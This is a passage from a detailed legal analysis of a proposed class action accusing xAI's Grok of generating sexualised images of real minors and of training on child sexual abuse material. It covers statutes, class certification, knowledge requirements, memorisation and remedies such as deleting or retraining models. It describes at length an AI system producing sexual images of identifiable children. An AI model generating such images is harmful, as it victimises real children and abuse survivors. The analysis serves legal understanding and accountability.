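
The government argued that AI had changed the situation because generated images now look real. Lee found that the Supreme Court had already rejected the government's arguments in *Free Speech Coalition*. He had misgivings about applying a 2002 ruling to current technology but considered himself bound by it.

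In a separate opinion, which Judge Kolar joined, Lee asked the Supreme Court for new guidance. He noted research that found hundreds of CSAM images in a major training dataset. If developers train models on such material, demand for generated images might increase demand for real ones, which would bring back the concerns behind *Osborne*. The government had not raised this point, and the record contained too little evidence to decide it.

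*Anderegg* does little to help xAI. The ruling protects images a person possesses privately at home, not images a company keeps on its servers or distributes, and the production and distribution charges against Anderegg remain in place. Doe also says that she is the real child in Grok's pictures, whereas the prosecutors in *Anderegg* could not identify a real child in the images.

In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, reasoning that obscenity has no protection whether the children are real or fictional. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court in March to review the use of § 1466A against a hand-drawn cartoon. The Eighth Circuit's ruling does not directly conflict with *Anderegg*, because the charge that failed there was for possession at home.

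### Four hypothetical images

If a user uploads an ordinary photo of a 15-year-old and a model turns it into an image of sexually explicit conduct, the identifiable-minor clause clearly covers the result, because the child is under 18 and recognisable. It does not matter that the original was innocent or that the body is artificial. If the result shows nudity but no sexual act, a court would still have to decide whether it is a lascivious exhibition. Much of the March case involves images of this general kind.

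**A child in swimwear.** A normal beach photo of a child is not child pornography, and an edit that puts a child in a bikini is not automatically child pornography either. But according to a note on Congress's intent, reprinted beside the U.S. Code's *Certain activities relating to material constituting or containing child pornography*, an "exhibition" need not involve nudity or even show the outline of the body through clothing. A swimwear image could therefore be a lascivious exhibition depending on its focus, the pose and the user's purpose, especially in the Ninth Circuit. Many of Grok's edits from the winter of 2025–26 probably don't meet that standard, however offensive they are.

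A photorealistic sexual image of a child who does not exist can meet the wording of the indistinguishable-image clause. *Free Speech Coalition* would still protect it unless it is obscene, and the 2003 defence would be available if no real minor was used to produce it. Prosecutors therefore tend to rely on § 1466A. Masha's Law does not list § 1466A among the crimes victims can sue over, and there is no real child to bring a claim. It might matter if the model was trained on real abuse images, because a prosecutor could then argue that real minors were used to produce the image.

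The scenario closest to Doe's allegation is one in which a user types a request, without uploading a photograph, and the model returns a new sexual image in which a known abuse victim is recognisable as a child. If the victim is still under 18 when the image is made, the identifiable-minor test doesn't require a source image. Doe is an adult, so she has to show that an image of her as a minor "was used in creating" the new one.

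She can argue that training is a form of use. Congress listed "creating" alongside "adapting" and "modifying", which suggests that it meant to cover more than edits to a single photograph. If a model learned her face from her childhood images and then reproduced it, it used those images in the ordinary sense of the word.

xAI can respond that the statute requires use in creating a particular picture, while training creates a model. A few files among billions may have no traceable effect on any one picture. On Doe's reading, xAI might add, every child in the training data has been used in every image the model makes. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the person must also be recognisable in the result, and almost none of those children would be.

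Doe's reading seems better if the new picture closely resembles the old ones, but it would extend the law. In *Boland*, *Mecham* and *Anderson*, the maker started with a photograph of an identifiable child, so none of those courts had to decide whether training was enough.

If the resemblance came instead from a user uploading one of the old images, Doe would meet the source-image requirement without proving anything about training. She would probably not meet it if the model worked only from photographs of her as an adult and made her look younger. A June 2026 case is consistent with that reading. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported that a jury in Springfield convicted a man who had used AI to depict female celebrities as minors. Prosecutors treated those pictures as obscene images, separate from the child pornography, all of which showed real children.

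Doe has other arguments if the source-image argument fails. A near-copy of an original abuse image could fall under the real-child clause, because producing the original involved a child. A realistic new image could fall under the indistinguishable-image clause, which applies regardless of who the child is or what the model used. She would then have to show that xAI's conduct is on the narrower list and persuade the judge that *Free Speech Coalition* does not protect a picture of a real victim.

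The production offence in the U.S. Code covers only an "adapted or modified depiction", so xAI could argue that a picture generated from a text request is neither adapted nor modified. The general bans on distributing and possessing child pornography have no such limit, so a plaintiff suing over a wholly new image would probably be safer relying on them.

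## Who is in the proposed class

If a judge certifies a class, Doe can win or lose on behalf of everyone in it, including people who have never heard of the case. Hetzscholdt paraphrases Doe's proposed class as people in the United States who were minors in images that Grok altered into child pornography, as federal law defines it. That fits a line from the complaint, quoted in the Irish Examiner, alleging that Grok did this "using real images of Plaintiff and class members".

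Hetzscholdt mentions no subclass, time window or exclusions. A start date would matter little, because Grok could not make images when xAI launched it in November 2023. An end date would matter more, and a judge would probably set one, because the class could keep growing for as long as Grok runs.

### What the definition leaves out

Membership in the class depends on what Grok produced, so a survivor whose abuse images went into the training data, but whom Grok never depicted, appears to fall outside it. That is odd because the training allegation sets the case apart; Ars Technica calls it the first suit to accuse xAI of training on CSAM. Survivors outside the class can still sue on their own and would benefit if a court ordered xAI to destroy the material, but they would get no money from Doe's case.

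The class definition also leaves out people whom Grok showed in sexualised pictures that don't meet the federal definition, as is probably the case for many of the bikini edits.

The word "altered" in the class definition could exclude Doe herself. It fits a user who uploads a photograph and asks Grok to change it, but fits less well if Grok was trained on her images and later generated a new picture from a typed request. xAI could then argue that Doe isn't a member of the class, as a class representative must be. She can reply that a picture derived from her old images is an alteration of them, or her lawyers can ask to reword the definition.

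Tying membership to the statute creates another risk. Judges are wary of a "fail-safe" class, one defined to include only people who win. If such a class loses, it has no members, so the judgment binds nobody and everyone can sue again. Doe's class is close to fail-safe, because a person belongs only if her picture is child pornography. It probably isn't truly fail-safe, because xAI could still win by showing that it lacked the required knowledge, and that judgment would bind the members.

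### Overlap with the March class

The original *Class Action Complaint* in the March case proposes a class of people in the United States whose real images as minors were "altered by xAI/Grok to produce sexualized images or videos". Their faces or other distinguishing features must be reasonably identifiable. "Sexualized" is broader than the federal definition, which avoids the fail-safe problem but includes people who have no claim under Masha's Law.

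| Person | August class | March class, as first proposed |
|---|---|---|
| A child whose ordinary photo Grok turned into an explicit image | In | In |
| A survivor whose old abuse image Grok altered | In | In, on the wording |
| A child whom Grok put in a bikini | Probably out | In, if the picture counts as sexualised |
| A survivor shown in a picture made from a text request alone | Unclear | Unclear |
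| A survivor whose images were only in the training data | Out | Out |

Nearly everyone in Doe's class would therefore also be in the March class. An exception is someone who can't be recognised in an explicit image, because two of the three clauses in the federal definition don't require a recognisable person.

The March plaintiffs amended their complaint in July, which may have narrowed the gap. Lieff Cabraser now describes two nationwide classes, one against xAI and one against Stability AI, each with a Tennessee subclass. They cover people whose real images as minors were used to produce "sexually explicit content".

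The definition of the March class fits survivors like Doe better than the argument made for it does. The original complaint says that "in all instances" the uploaded pictures were lawful until Grok altered them, but a picture that already showed abuse was already unlawful. This is a good reason to give known survivors their own class or subclass.

The January class is broader still. Bloomberg Government reports that it includes anyone, adult or minor, whom Grok depicted in a sexualised image without consent. One plaintiff in that case, whose father allegedly used Grok on images of her as a minor, could belong to all three classes. She couldn't collect three times for the same injury, and if one case settled first, the settlement could end her claims in the others unless she opted out.

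### The four basic requirements

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 23 governs class actions. At the class certification stage, the judge no longer assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Doe needs evidence that her class meets all four requirements of Rule 23(a) and fits one of the categories in Rule 23(b).

Numerosity requires a class too large for everyone to join the suit individually. Courts often accept about 40 people. CyberScoop reports that Doe's suit refers to "thousands" of members, and the Daily Journal writes of thousands of minors, though many of them, like Doe, would be adults by now. xAI's best reply is that nobody has counted the people, only the images. Doe should still meet this requirement, because she needs only dozens of members.

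The leading Supreme Court case on commonality is *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), which rejected a class of about 1.5 million female employees. Class members must share a question whose answer resolves an issue central to all their claims at once. The March complaint lists ten questions as common, including whether xAI knew that Grok was producing CSAM and whether it could have added more safeguards, and Doe can use most of them.

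xAI can answer that knowing what Grok is capable of differs from knowing what a particular picture shows. It might have known about an image that someone reported and not about one that no employee ever saw. Its safeguards also changed over time. But one common question is enough, and whether xAI screened its training data or its outputs against lists of known CSAM has the same answer for large groups of members.

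Typicality, which requires Doe's claim to resemble those of the people she represents, is harder for her to show. The claims are very similar in general terms, because the same company allegedly used the same product to turn real images of children into child pornography. But most members' images were probably made from innocent photographs, whereas Doe's were made from images that were already illegal and on a list of hash values. xAI also has arguments that apply to her and not to a 14-year-old, such as the claim that nothing it did victimised her "while a minor". A judge may refuse a representative if defences specific to her are likely to become the focus of the case.

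In a passage of her complaint quoted by Ars Technica, Doe alleges that offenders discussed making AI images of her and other "known, legacy, victims of CSAM". Doe would be a typical member of a class limited to those victims.

The adequacy requirement concerns conflicts of interest and the quality of the lawyers. In Doe's favour, she has a strong personal reason to pursue xAI, and every class member gains from proof that it broke the law. The best argument against her is that members may want different things. Someone with heavy therapy costs and lost earnings might prefer to prove her actual damages, while someone with a smaller loss would take the fixed $150,000. Doe might also give up something on the claims about Grok's outputs to win more on the claims about its training, which matter less to members whose abuse was never photographed. Subclasses with separate lawyers could address both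 conflicts.

### Damages class or injunction class

To seek damages for the class, Doe would normally ask the court to certify it under Rule 23(b)(3), which requires that common questions predominate over individual ones and that a class action be superior to separate suits.

Her best argument on predominance is that the expensive questions to litigate are the same for every class member: how xAI built Grok, what its staff knew and which safeguards they left out. The fixed award also helps, because the court wouldn't have to calculate each member's losses.

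But each member would have to show that she is the person in the picture, that she was a minor in the source image, and that Grok rather than another tool made the altered image. Someone would then have to decide whether the picture meets the federal definition. For nude images without a sexual act, that can mean applying the *Dost* factors one picture at a time. Users' contracts with X could also divide the class. KQED reports that X has told its users since November 2024 to bring their suits in northern Texas, so xAI might argue that members with X accounts can't sue in San Jose while others can.

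Whether a class action is superior to individual suits is also open to dispute. A possible award of $150,000 plus lawyers' fees makes an individual suit affordable, and families are already bringing them. Potts Law Firm has announced its fourth case against xAI, on behalf of a child in Arkansas. Doe can reply that many victims don't know they have a claim, and that others would find a suit of their own too painful or too risky. In a class action, only the representatives have to come forward. Victims' fear of exposure is reasonable, as a judge found in July when letting women who are suing xAI remain pseudonymous (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*).

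Predominance looks like the requirement Doe is most likely to fail, at least for a class that mixes known survivors with everyone else.

An injunction class under Rule 23(b)(2) avoids the predominance test. The defendant must have treated the class in a way that lets one order help every member, such as an order to screen Grok's outputs or delete illegal files. This type of class fits the case well because xAI's decisions about safeguards applied across the whole product. However, *Dukes* bars individual damages claims from this kind of class. Members must also face a real risk of future harm, and xAI would argue that its later restrictions have removed that risk. Doe can point to the offenders' messages about making more images of her, and to any files that xAI still holds.

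As a compromise, Rule 23(c)(4) lets a judge certify only particular issues. One trial could decide what xAI knew and whether it possessed or distributed the images, and members could then prove the rest of their claims separately. The March plaintiffs ask for this as a fallback.

### Members who don't know they were depicted

Under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), every member of a federal class action needs a concrete injury to recover damages, even if the defendant violated a statute. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held that those 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm, similar to defamation, and could sue over the inaccurate files. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts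 about them had stayed in TransUnion's records.

A member of Doe's class may not need to know about her picture to meet this test. If Grok delivered the picture to a user, another person saw her in it, much as businesses received the false reports. This reasoning should cover pictures requested privately as well as those posted on X.

The difficult case is a picture that Grok generated but a filter blocked before anyone saw it. *Doe v. Boland* (2012) suggests that the injury occurs when someone creates the image. But that ruling came nine years before *TransUnion*, and Dean Boland had shown his images to other people in court. xAI could argue that a blocked picture is like the credit-file alerts in *TransUnion* that were never sent to third parties.

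*TransUnion* left open whether a judge must remove uninjured people before certifying a class. The Supreme Court agreed to address a version of that question in *Labcorp v. Davis* but dismissed the case in June 2025 without answering it. The Ninth Circuit allows a class to include some uninjured people, as long as identifying and removing them later wouldn't outweigh the questions common to the class.

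It also doesn't require a plaintiff to show, before certification, that she can easily identify every member. Doe would still need a plan for notifying them, because members of a damages class must receive the best notice practicable.

Known survivors would be the easiest to find. NCMEC or law enforcement could compare stored Grok images with existing series and contact the people in them through the systems that already notify victims. Doe chose to receive such alerts, according to Ars Technica. Because news of another image can be traumatic, a class notice could follow each survivor's existing choice about alerts.

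People whose ordinary photographs Grok altered are harder to trace. Police sometimes identify them after an arrest. The three original March plaintiffs learned from law enforcement that AI-generated files depicting them were in NCMEC's database. xAI's records might connect an image to the account used to request it, and investigators could then work out whom the user knew.

Those records may be poor. Lieff Cabraser says NCMEC found that police could not act on 90% of xAI's reports, because the company had left out information about users. For Jane Doe 4, one of the March plaintiffs, xAI allegedly sent NCMEC the original photograph but none of the images Grok had made from it. The remaining members might hear of the case only through advertisements, and a damages judgment could bind them even if they never saw the ads.

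### The Pornhub classes

The nearest precedents are two cases against Pornhub's owner, Aylo (formerly MindGeek). In late 2023, federal judges certified classes in *Doe v. MindGeek*, in the Central District of California, and *Doe v. MG Freesites*, in the Northern District of Alabama. Both classes consist of people who were under 18 when they appeared in videos or images on the company's websites, and both sue under trafficking and child pornography laws.

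The company had argued that individual questions would outweigh the common ones. The judges gave more weight to its practices for checking and removing content, which applied to all class members. In December 2024 the Alabama judge also rejected the company's Section 230 defence. Neither class had gone to trial by then, and a judge can change or withdraw a certification order at any point before final judgment.

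These rulings help Doe, though they don't bind the court in San Jose. Her class would raise more individual questions than the Pornhub classes, which concern recordings of real minors. With Grok, the court also has to decide who made each picture, whether it derives from a real person's image and whether it is explicit enough. For known survivors, the authorities have already established the victim's identity and age, so a class limited to them would be more like the Pornhub classes.

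### What a class award could come to

If 1,000 members each prove a violation and take the fixed sum of $150,000, the total is $150 million, before lawyers' fees and any punitive damages. This assumes one award per person, which is the more natural reading of Masha's Law but is not settled.

A very large total award could be unconstitutional. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a class won $925 million over about 1.85 million unlawful phone calls, at $500 a call. The Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to consider whether the total was so disproportionate that it violated due process, even though $500 was lawful for each call. xAI could make the same argument, though $150,000 for a sexual image of a child is easier to defend than $500 for a phone call.

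The fixed award of $150,000 most likely goes to each person rather than for each image. Multiplying it by the estimate of 23,338 Grok images that appeared to show children, which gives about $3.5 billion, would therefore not produce a meaningful total. Lieff Cabraser says one man used a single photograph of Jane Doe 4 to generate roughly 7,000 images. At that rate, 23,338 images would represent just over three people, and three awards would total $450,000.

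The researchers also didn't establish that the people in the pictures were real, under 18 or in the United States, all of which class members must be. The class could still be larger than 23,338, because the estimate covers only 11 days and leaves out private images.

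## Liability for training on abuse material

Doe makes two claims about how xAI trained Grok. The first is that the training data included the original images of her abuse. The second is that xAI feeds public X posts and Grok's own pictures back into training, so abuse material Grok makes now can affect what it makes later. A court could accept one claim without the other, because the claims concern different files and xAI may have known different things about each set.

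In a press statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It*, Doe's lead lawyer, Sarah London, states the dataset claim as fact, accusing xAI of "knowingly training its models on images of the horrific abuse she suffered". The complaint makes only a conditional claim about recycling: "If such material entered training, its influence likely will persist".

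### The evidence for each claim

Ars Technica reported that the complaint gives little detail on the claim about xAI's training data, and the published parts support that claim only by inference. According to CyberScoop, Doe alleges that police submissions to NCMEC have included "hundreds of thousands of files" of her abuse. xAI trained its image model, Aurora, on billions of examples from the internet, and Grok then allegedly produced new pictures of her.

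Because the images circulated widely, it is more likely that xAI's web crawler, the program that collects pages and files for training, picked one up, but the alternative explanation, that a user uploaded one, is also more likely. The CSAM of her allegedly found "on xAI" would show only that the images reached the company's services, not that they were in its training data.

Doe bases the recycling claim mainly on xAI's terms. She argues that the terms make public X posts and Grok's outputs training data by default, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026). CyberScoop reports that she infers Grok probably took in any CSAM posted on X over the past year. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes the alleged practice as an existing one, in which xAI "recycles" abusive outputs. The terms alone can't prove that, because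 xAI might still filter out files that the terms allow it to use for training.

Aurora came out a year before the surge in sexual images, so pictures from the surge could have influenced only models that xAI trained or updated afterwards.

### What xAI has disclosed about its data

In 2024, X began using posts to train Grok unless users opted out, which they could at first do only on the website. The setting, quoted in MacRumors' *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users* (2024), allowed X to train on people's posts and their "interactions, inputs and results with Grok". The Swiss data protection commissioner's *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (FDPIC, 2025) confirmed that users could object to this use of their public posts.

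xAI's privacy policy covers the wider web. ConductAtlas' *Publicly available data used for model training*, from a site that archives companies' terms, quotes the line "We use information that is publicly available on the internet to train our models". Another clause archived by ConductAtlas says that Grok "uses public posts shared on X", but this could simply mean that Grok searches X when it answers a question.

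The best evidence of the company's actual training practice is a document that the EU's AI Act requires. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated two weeks before Doe sued, states that the company trained the model on more than a billion images, including images from X. The company also used AI-generated images, and it generates synthetic data with its own models. The version from five weeks earlier, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), mentioned "social media images" without naming X.

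This supports part of the recycling claim, because xAI does train on X images and AI-made images. But the summary describes a model that produces text, not the one that makes Grok's pictures. Synthetic data that staff generate for a particular purpose also differs from what users request.

xAI says it screens out potentially illegal content with "filtering, keyword-based rules and model-based classifiers", which are programs trained to recognise a type of content. It doesn't mention comparing files with hash lists of known CSAM. That omission matters for Doe because her images are already on such a list, so hash matching is the method best suited to finding them. It isn't proof that xAI skipped this step, since "filtering" could include it.

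xAI's older disclosures contain even less about training data. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which draws on xAI's publications about Grok 3, gives the company zero on all 20 training-data indicators.

### What xAI's data workers saw

Current and former xAI workers have said they came across AI-generated CSAM on the job. These reports all come from one investigation, Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* (2025). According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’*, Business Insider interviewed 30 workers, and 12 described encountering sexually explicit material, some of it involving child abuse.

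Much of the material the workers described came from Grok users' requests for sexual content. Some workers said they had come across images, videos and audio files related to CSAM. In the published accounts, no worker reports seeing a known abuse image in data collected from the web, so the investigation offers little support for the dataset claim.

It is more useful for the recycling claim. These workers reviewed conversations and outputs to improve Grok, so abuse material was reaching the part of xAI that prepares training data. The material may have gone no further, because reviewers can flag files for engineers to leave out. Still, a company generally knows what its employees learn at work, so xAI would struggle to argue that it did not know the material was there.

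Tangermann notes in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* that xAI made no reports to NCMEC for 2024. The company says it has made more than 73,000 in 2026, according to Tech Times UK. These later reports could help either side. They show that xAI can now recognise a large amount of CSAM and could keep it out of training. But if discovery showed that xAI trained on files it had reported, Doe would have strong evidence of knowledge.

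### How often datasets contain abuse images

Researchers have found CSAM in large image datasets before. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion links to captioned images. Developers had used the list to train models including Stable Diffusion. Thiel first used hash matching to check entries that LAION's own software had marked as likely to be unsafe, then searched for similar entries. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection helped verify the results.

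Thiel found 3,226 entries of suspected CSAM in LAION's dataset, and outside checks confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links had stopped working and hash lists contain only known images. LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed.

In October 2025 the Canadian Centre reported that NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers used to build nudity detectors, contained about 680 known or suspected CSAM images. More than 120 of these showed identified or known victims from Canada and the United States.

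| Dataset | Size | Known or suspected CSAM | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | about 5.85 billion links | 3,226 | about 1 in 1.8 million |
| NudeNet | more than 700,000 images | about 680 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Suspected CSAM is more than 1,700 times as common in NudeNet as in LAION-5B, probably because NudeNet's makers were collecting nude pictures. At the LAION-5B rate, a billion unfiltered images would include about 550 suspected CSAM files. A developer that added large amounts of pornography so that its model could make sexual pictures would probably collect many more.

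The problem appears to persist. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected CSAM files in data it gathered for AI training during 2025. Amazon said it removed the material before training, and that it had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, producing many false alarms. NCMEC complained that it could do little with Amazon's reports because they didn't say where the files came from.

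Tangermann cites NCMEC's count of more than 440,000 reports of AI-related CSAM in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 6,000 a year earlier. According to Bloomberg, Amazon accounted for the vast majority of the 2025 total, so most of the jump reflects one company scanning its training data and isn't evidence that people were generating 70 times as much abuse material.

A developer who trains on the open web without hash matching is therefore likely to collect some CSAM. This doesn't show that xAI collected images of Doe, though hers are more likely than most to be collected because so many copies are in circulation.

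### Which steps in training could be crimes

Doe has to match what xAI did with the files to the acts that § 2252A prohibits, because federal law has no separate offence of training on child pornography.

| Step | Possible offence | Main difficulty for Doe |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading a file | Receipt, § 2252A(a)(2) | xAI must have known what it was receiving at the time |
| Storing it | Possession, § 2252A(a)(5)(B) | xAI must have known what it held, though it could have learned this later |
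| Copying it within a data centre | Reproduction, § 2252A(a)(3)(A) | The offence covers only copying for distribution |
| Sending it to a data centre in another state | Transportation, § 2252A(a)(1) | xAI must have known what it was sending |
| Opening it to write a label | Access with intent to view, § 2252A(a)(5)(B) | A worker who opens the next file in a queue may not intend to view child pornography |
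| Giving it to an outside contractor | Distribution, § 2252A(a)(2) | xAI must have known what it was handing over |

Possession is Doe's best option. It lasts as long as xAI keeps the file, so she can rely on anything the company learned during that time. She also doesn't have to prove that the file changed the model, because knowingly keeping an abuse image on a server is an offence even if xAI never trained on it.

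Reproduction is a poor fit for training because, although the software may copy a file thousands of times, those copies normally stay inside the company. Labelling often involves no human viewer, because developers can use another model to write captions.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a copyright case in the same federal district, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Doe could likewise win on how xAI obtained or kept her images, even if the judge found nothing unlawful in the training itself. xAI could not rely on fair use, though, because child pornography law has no such exception.

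### What xAI would have to know

In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court read "knowingly" in a closely related statute to cover both the sexual content of the material and the fact that it shows a minor. Under that reading, xAI would not be liable for one picture in a collection of a billion just because it knew it held the collection.

A company that never looked at its data has the strongest defense. In *United States v. Kuchinski* (2006), a man's browser had automatically saved thousands of abuse images to a hidden folder. The Ninth Circuit held that those images could not count against him at sentencing without evidence that he knew about the folder. A crawler also saves files automatically, so xAI can make a similar argument. Federal law requires online services to report CSAM once they know of it, but not to search for it.

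But xAI's engineers built the crawler and know where it stores files. They may not know what every file shows, but they could check more easily than someone who doesn't know a folder exists.

A developer that skips hash matching looks more culpable, but it may only have been careless. Courts treat wilful blindness, or deliberate ignorance, as equivalent to knowledge. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), wilful blindness requires more than recklessness. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it.

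Doe would therefore want evidence that xAI decided not to check its training data. An email in which a manager rejected hash matching because it might find abuse material would be strong evidence. Her case would be much weaker if nobody at xAI thought of hash matching, or if engineers sincerely believed that their classifiers would catch everything. Amazon's scanning shows that a large developer can check its training data, but not why another developer didn't.

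General warnings help Doe somewhat. xAI began collecting web data for Grok 4.5 in January 2024, weeks after Thiel's study became public, so its staff had reason to expect that a large web dataset would contain some CSAM. In Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), former engineer Devin Kim alleges that he told managers in December 2024 that AI safety had too few resources. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

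These accounts suggest that xAI neglected safety, but neither shows that anyone warned it about abuse images in its training data. Kim says he raised risks that mainly concerned weapons and bias.

A specific warning would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the Canadian Centre sent a notice identifying one of Doe's images, and xAI removed the post but kept a copy for training. From then on, xAI would have trouble denying that it knowingly possessed the image. If the notice went to X Corp., Doe would also have to show that it reached the people responsible at xAI.

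Because liability requires knowledge, a developer that scans its data for abuse material can be more exposed than a careless one that does not. Congress partly addressed this by limiting the liability of online services that report CSAM and preserve it for the authorities. Doe can also argue that the rule on wilful blindness exists to stop companies from gaining by refusing to look.

### The defence for one or two images

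Section 2252A(d) protects a defendant who possessed fewer than three images of child pornography and, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy each image or reported it to law enforcement and gave officers access. The defendant must not have let anyone other than law enforcement see the images.

The defence was written for criminal charges of possession, so xAI would first have to persuade the judge that it applies in a civil suit. The defence doesn't cover receipt or distribution.

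Even then, it would rarely help a company that trains on web data. At the rate found in LAION-5B, a dataset would contain more than two suspected images once it exceeded about 3.6 million pictures, and xAI reports using more than a billion for Grok 4.5. The limit also appears to cover all the child pornography a defendant possesses, not just images of the person suing, so one image of Doe and two of other children would exceed it.

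### Whether a model contains its training images

If xAI deleted its training files, would it still possess the images through the model? A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a program adjusts as it processes examples. Most images influence the weights only slightly. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on about two billion images and fit in a file of roughly four gigabytes, or about two bytes per image, which is far too little to store them all.

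Image models can reproduce some of their training images in recognisable form, which researchers call memorisation. For *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of 350,000 of the most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. An automated comparison found 94 near-copies of training images, or about one for every 3,700 captions.

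Memorisation was therefore rare even among the images most likely to show it, and most of the copied images had appeared at least 100 times in the training data. Doe's images might be at greater risk of memorisation than an ordinary family photo because so many copies exist. But developers often remove duplicates before training, and resizing or cropping a picture affects whether software recognises it as a duplicate.

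A model can also learn what someone looks like without memorising any one picture. If Grok generated a new image in which Doe was recognisable, that could support her claim that xAI trained on images of her, but it wouldn't prove that the weights contain a copy of one.

The federal possession offence covers any "material that contains an image of child pornography". Congress defined a visual depiction to include electronically stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". If a short request reliably makes a model reproduce an abuse image, Doe can argue that the model's weights are such data, much like a compressed file.

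xAI's best reply is that this reading would go too far. A capable model can generate illegal pictures that were never in its training data, and it would be strange to say that it already contains all of them. The argument is persuasive for new pictures but weaker for a memorised one, because that picture existed before the model did.

Two copyright rulings from November 2025 reached different results on a similar question. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court considered nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple requests. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as reproduction under copyright law, even though the model stored them only as numerical values.

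In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store or reproduce them. Getty had already dropped its claim over the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

The rulings differ partly because the facts did. The Munich court found that the model had memorised the lyrics at issue, whereas the London case proceeded on the basis that the weights stored none of Getty's photographs. Doe would want to show that the model memorised her images. Without that evidence, her case is closer to *Getty*.

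Neither ruling binds an American court, and Getty received permission to appeal. Both rulings also interpret copyright statutes, under which a company can infringe without knowing it. Doe would still have to prove that xAI knew Grok's weights contained an image of her, even if a judge in San Jose accepted that they did.

In *United States v. Flyer* (2011), the Ninth Circuit overturned Flyer's conviction for possessing deleted files recoverable only with forensic software, because prosecutors had not shown that he knew of the files or could access them. xAI has far more control over its model than Flyer had over those files, but it could similarly argue that it cannot find or open an image hidden in the weights.

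### How Doe could prove what was in the data

Doe needs records showing how xAI built the datasets for Grok's image models. Useful records would include lists of web addresses, file hashes, filter results and logs linking each dataset to a model. Kim's lawyers describe an internal platform, Starfleet Academy, that thousands of workers used to collect training data. Its records might show what reviewers flagged and what happened next, though files from the web crawler may be recorded elsewhere.

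xAI will probably resist. It sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. The trial judge refused to block the law and xAI appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*. The outcome may matter little to Doe, because the law requires only a high-level summary. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to disclose trade secrets under strict confidentiality.

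The obvious test is to compare the hashes of xAI's files with those of Doe's known images. The comparison should include perceptual hashes, which also match close copies, in case xAI resized or compressed the files. A match would show that xAI had the file, and the training logs could then show whether xAI trained on it. Finding no match would weaken Doe's claim but not disprove it, since xAI may have deleted files or used images not among those known.

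Dean Boland's case showed that working on a lawsuit is no excuse for having child pornography, so Doe's lawyers cannot simply ask xAI for copies of this evidence. It would be safer to run the comparison on xAI's own systems under a court order and give the lawyers only the results. Law enforcement could examine any matching files.

Testing the model raises the same problem, because asking Grok to reproduce the images could create new CSAM. Statistical tests can estimate whether a model was trained on a given file, and they don't require the model to generate a picture. But they are often unreliable for large models, so their results would probably support the dataset records but could not replace them.

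### Destroying the data or the model

Press accounts differ on what Doe wants xAI to destroy. The Star reports that she wants the company to destroy any illegal material it holds, which would include original abuse images in a dataset. The Daily Journal and Tech Times UK refer to material that Grok generated. Gizmodo says this would include generated images available for training. None reports that she asked xAI to destroy Grok itself.

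An order to destroy the files is easier to justify, since xAI has no right to keep child pornography. The court would first need to preserve the evidence, perhaps by having xAI report the files and transfer them to law enforcement before deleting its copies. The order would also need to cover backups and copies held by contractors. xAI could keep the hashes, which contain no viewable image, to detect and block the same files in future.

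Deleting the files would not change a model that had already trained on them, which is one of Doe's main complaints. She argues that the files could continue to influence Grok's pictures, according to Tech Times UK. A judge could order xAI to block certain outputs, stop using the model or retrain it on clean data.

Blocking outputs is the cheapest option, but it leaves the weights unchanged. Developers can also try "unlearning", adjusting a model so that it no longer produces certain material. Researchers have shown that supposedly erased material can sometimes come back, so a judge might require independent tests. Retraining from scratch is the most reliable remedy but also the most expensive.

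A remedy might have to extend to later models. xAI made Grok 4.6 by adjusting Grok 4.5, and it generated some of the training data for Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3. If xAI developed its image models in a similar way, replacing one version could leave the influence of the abuse images in its successors.

American regulators have made companies delete models before. In a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos without proper consent. In the *Bartz* settlement of 2025, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated book files but not the models it had trained.

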